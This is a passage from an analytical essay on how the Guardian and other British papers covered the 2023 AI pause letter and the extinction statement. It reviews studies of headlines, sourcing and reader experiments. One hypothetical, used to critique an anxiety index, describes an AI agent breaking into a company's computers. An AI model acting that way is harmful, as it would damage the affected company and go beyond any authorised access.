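None of these columns states the Guardian's own view, which would have to come from a leader. The bibliographies and press accounts covering the Guardian's 2023 reports and columns on AI mention no leader on the pause letter or the extinction statement. The paper may have published one, but its position on both is unknown.

Horváthová finds Marche's criticism of capitalism in line with the Guardian's general politics, which may help explain why his column appealed to its editors. But they also published pieces by Russell and Freedland that spring, so Marche's column should not be taken as the paper's own position.

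Other publications did take a stand. The Irish Times (2023) ran a leader on 31 March, two days after the letter became news, under a headline that called for "time to pause". It raised the spread of misinformation and asked whether developers should bear responsibility for their machines, recalling that social media companies had once claimed to be mere hosts. The Spectator, a British weekly magazine, took the opposite view on restraining the technology in its June leader, *Don't stifle AI* (2023). It granted that AI might become an "uncontrollable, possibly existential threat", but said the mood in Brussels, Washington and London had swung from complacency to panic.

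The Guardian (2025) later published a leader on Britain's AI strategy, on 18 August 2025, under a headline that called the risk "dependency dressed up in digital hype". In the summary beneath it, the paper objects that the plans seem to give up national sovereignty in return for "phantom efficiency", with public services supplying data and power while American technology companies take the rewards. So by 2025 the paper officially doubted some of the promised benefits of AI and disliked who stood to profit. Neither the headline nor the summary mentions extinction, and a view about corporate power does not settle the question of extinction risk.

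## What studies of the press found

Several groups of researchers have analysed newspaper coverage of AI from the months around the pause letter, and most included the Guardian. Their counts make it possible to compare the Guardian with its rivals. But the four studies known to include the Guardian stopped collecting articles on 30 or 31 May 2023, and the extinction statement came out on 30 May, so they cover the pause letter and the argument over it but at most two days of reporting on the statement.

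### Warnings in British headlines

Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, searched British news outlets from January to May 2023 for headlines about AI or chatbots. They read the 671 headlines they found and sorted them into themes. The largest theme, "impending danger", had 248 headlines (37%). The Guardian was one of six newspapers with enough headlines for the researchers to count separately.

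| Theme | The Guardian | All outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Impending danger | 31 (32%) | 248 (37%) |
| Explanation | 36 (37%) | 173 (26%) |
| Negative capabilities | 14 (14%) | 77 (11%) |
| Positive capabilities | 5 (5%) | 89 (13%) |
| Journalists' experiments with AI | 6 (6%) | 28 (4%) |
| Humour | 5 (5%) | 24 (4%) |
| Unclassified | 0 | 32 (5%) |

The Guardian's headlines warned of danger slightly less often than average and much less often than those of The Times (47%). The Guardian also had the largest share of explanatory headlines and the smallest share of positive ones. Its gap from the average on danger was about five headlines, which another reader might have classified differently, so the safest conclusion is that the paper was no more alarmist than its rivals.

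"Impending danger" covers much more than extinction. Roe and Perkins's examples include a Daily Mail headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk. Horváthová cites the 37% figure in a passage about fears of an AI takeover, but the figure does not measure those fears.

Roe and Perkins found few clear differences between left-wing and right-wing papers. They suggest that the Guardian leaned towards ethical issues, citing its headlines on AI's negative capabilities, but the Daily Mail (23%) and the Independent (19%) had a larger share of such headlines. That category also includes stories with little ethical content, such as one about a fall in Google's share price after its chatbot got an answer wrong.

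### The AI anxiety index

A second study gives a less flattering picture of the Guardian. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, compared one national and one regional newspaper from each of five countries. Their 1,682 headlines run from June 2022 to May 2023, six months on either side of ChatGPT's release. They scored each headline on an AI anxiety index, which runs from 0 to 10 and measures how far a headline presents AI as autonomous, opaque and threatening. They built it in four steps:

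1. They recorded features of each headline, mostly with software. These included whether AI was the one acting, whether the verb described something humans do, and how many pronouns, questions and references to the future there were. An AI model judged whether the headline showed AI as dehumanising people, escaping control, replacing humans or being dangerous in the wrong hands.
2. They dropped five features that fitted poorly with the others and put the remaining nine on a common scale.
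3. They ran a principal component analysis, a technique that condenses overlapping measurements into a few weighted sums that keep as much of the variation as possible. They kept three of these sums.
4. They added the three together and rescaled the total.

The Guardian ranked second of the ten newspapers, behind the Manchester Evening News and just ahead of the New York Times, although its score fell by 6.23% after ChatGPT's release. The ranking compares the newspapers over the whole year, while the percentage compares the Guardian's headlines with its own earlier ones. La Voz de Galicia, a Spanish regional paper, finished last even though its score rose by 59%.

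The Guardian ran 54 headlines about AI in the first six months and about 266, or 4.93 times as many, in the next six. The number of headlines multiplied by their average score rose about 4.6-fold. A regular reader would have seen a much larger number of unsettling headlines about AI in spring 2023 than in the previous summer, even though the average headline had become slightly calmer. The drop in the average score could easily be noise, since a few unusual headlines among the first 54 would be enough to produce it.

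The index also has low reliability. Sanguinetti and Palomo report a McDonald's omega of 0.587. Omega runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how consistently a set of items measures the same thing, and researchers often look for at least 0.7. The index reached 0.587 only after Sanguinetti and Palomo removed the five weakest features. One feature they kept, the number of people, places and organisations in a headline, tended to move in the opposite direction to the rest. They count fewer names as a sign of more anxiety because they think specific people and places tie a story to reality.

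Some of the Guardian's headlines show how this scoring can mislead. The headline on Marche's column denied that the apocalypse was coming, but it used "we" and named nobody, and both features raise a headline's score. Hern's headline on the pause letter named Elon Musk, which lowers the score. The study attributes the Guardian's high score partly to its international readership, which leads it to use fewer local names, and to its use of questions and other devices that attract clicks. It also mentions the Guardian's critical opinion articles by well-known writers. The Guardian's second place therefore reflects its house style as well as its view of AI, and the study did not ask readers whether the headlines made them anxious.

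Sanguinetti and Palomo treat the picture of AI as an autonomous "alien" as a misconception, and the index reflects that judgement. An accurate headline about an AI agent breaking into a company's computers would score highly, because the AI acts on its own and the event is dangerous. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a newspaper is exaggerating or accurately reporting something alarming.

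### Whom journalists quoted

Complaints that technology companies dominate coverage of AI predate ChatGPT. In 2018, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism analysed 760 British articles about AI. According to Horváthová, 33% of the distinct sources came from industry, nearly twice the share from universities and six times the share from government. Musk appeared in 12% of the articles. The British press was therefore already giving him prominence before the Guardian put him at the front of its pause-letter headlines.

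Horváthová looked for the same pattern in articles about existential risk. She searched a newspaper database for British articles from the six months after ChatGPT's release that combined AI with words such as "extinction" or "doomsday". Of the 423 results, 196 were relevant, and 30 of those came from the Guardian, including its Sunday sister paper. Only the Daily Mail (32) and the Independent (31) had more. Most of the 196 relevant articles mentioned existential risk only in passing.

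She then read five articles closely, choosing them for variety. She found that they relied on a small group of people, especially Altman, Musk and Hinton, many of whom had a stake in the industry. The articles tended to present academics and company leaders as a single group of "experts", a word also used in the Guardian's headline on the extinction statement. Few of the people quoted came from outside computing, business or government, and all the sources were men from rich countries.

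The finding is plausible, but it is little evidence about the Guardian's reporting, because the only Guardian article among the five was Marche's column. Horváthová singles out that column as the only article that really questioned the motives of those giving the warnings. The articles that troubled her most came from the Daily Mail and the Independent. Her dissertation does not show whether Hern or Abdul relied on industry voices.

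Horváthová describes herself as "in opposition to the discourses focused on distant and abstract potential outcomes of AI" and says that her left-wing politics affected how she read the articles. Her openness helps readers, but a close reading of five articles leaves a lot of room for such views to shape the result.

She also twice wrongly names the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the founder of the Future of Life Institute. She may have been thinking of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford. The mistake does not affect her count of who was quoted, but it weakens her account of the networks behind the warnings, in which Bostrom is an important figure. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the danger widely known.

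*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), a much larger study, offers some indirect evidence about sources. It covers 5,846 articles from 18 heavily visited English-language news sites, including the Guardian. Software labelled each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning or a statement. Labels for leadership, which cover chief executives as well as presidents and ministers, rose from 0.6% of all labels before ChatGPT's release to 1.1% afterwards. Ryazanov and colleagues suspect that industry's dominance had grown, but they did not check who the speakers were, and they give no separate results on this for the Guardian.

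### The signatories nobody quoted

For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. The signatories gave a different account from the one in the headlines, and reporters could have heard it by calling more of them.

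Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he thought AI too important to leave to the free market. Others wanted to make regulators act or to give developers an excuse to slow down. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the low pay and poor treatment of content moderators, a concern he shared with the letter's critics. A minority feared extinction, including the software researcher James Koppel, who argued that even a 1% chance would be reason enough to stop.

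The headline on Hern's report, which refers to giant "digital minds", fits Koppel's views better than Vardi's. But the interviewees wanted publicity. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, signed partly because the letter's famous names gave it "a potential for public impact". Putting Musk in the headline brought them publicity but drew attention away from their own reasons for signing.

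The sample is small and probably skewed. About three quarters of those contacted did not contribute, and the authors made a special effort to reach signatories at their own university. The interviews took place after critics had attacked the letter as science fiction, which may have encouraged some signatories to play down its more dramatic passages. Even so, these problems do not easily explain why a signatory would reject nearly every line of the letter.

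### Did talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

One way to test the distraction argument's causal claim is to look at news coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues found that coverage became more fearful. The share of articles with at least one label for danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became about three times as common relative to other labels. They also read 400 of the sentences about danger and found that much of the increase came from mentions of specific abuses such as fraud, and much of the rest from vague references to "AI risks".

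The share of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence, the kind of system that most extinction scenarios involve, stayed at about 1.9% after ChatGPT's release, although the number rose from 15 to 100 because there was much more news about AI. These mentions are an imperfect proxy for coverage of extinction risk, since an article can discuss extinction without using the term.

Later studies covering more countries also found plenty of attention to present harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), existential risks made up only about 3.5% of the negative effects of AI that a language model identified in news articles. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, examined articles from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the British articles, 38.0% covered malicious use of AI, 36.8% socioeconomic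 or environmental harm, and 21.2% discrimination or toxic content. It is unclear whether either study sampled the Guardian. The figures also do not show how much more attention present harms would have received without the talk of extinction.

An experiment can address that problem, at least for individual readers. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them publicly before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results later. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about existential risks, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how large their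 impact would be, though not every experiment included all three questions.

The table shows the effect of reading about existential risks. The P values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and a low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
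| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks. Ratings for all but one of the immediate harms also went up slightly, which suggests that the headlines didn't distract people from those harms. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

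The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. Study 3, which was larger and recruited only in the United States, did not reproduce it. Study 3's effect and unadjusted P value of 0.45 imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one looks unlikely, at least among Americans. Only Study 2 included British participants, who made up half its sample. British readers may therefore react differently, which is relevant to coverage in a British newspaper.

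The experiments also differ from ordinary newspaper reading. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times and showed them to participants once, whereas Guardian readers in 2023 saw such stories for months. Rating scales also let people rate every risk highly, while distraction is about what people neglect when their time is limited. The first two studies did ask participants to rank risks, but the published test uses the separate ratings.

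Some readers have overstated the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats it as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Critics such as Gebru and Lazar worried mainly about power and policy. Editors and ministers face limits that survey participants do not, because a front page has room for only a few stories and a government department has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human traits to AI, concludes that experiments count against the idea that talk of extinction risk distracts individuals from present harms, but do not settle whether it affects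 institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. Bhuiyan's Guardian report described this kind of effect in Britain, where the emphasis on apocalyptic risk helped business.

The claim that talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms also needs evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks the argument into steps and finds each one doubtful. One step is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draw attention from present harms. But ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment and the fear. The authors accept that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves, but that would be a result of lobbying, which executives can do without mentioning extinction.

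A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract from more immediate problems, according to the 2024 paper *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee listed cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation among the near-term risks but did not rule out catastrophe.
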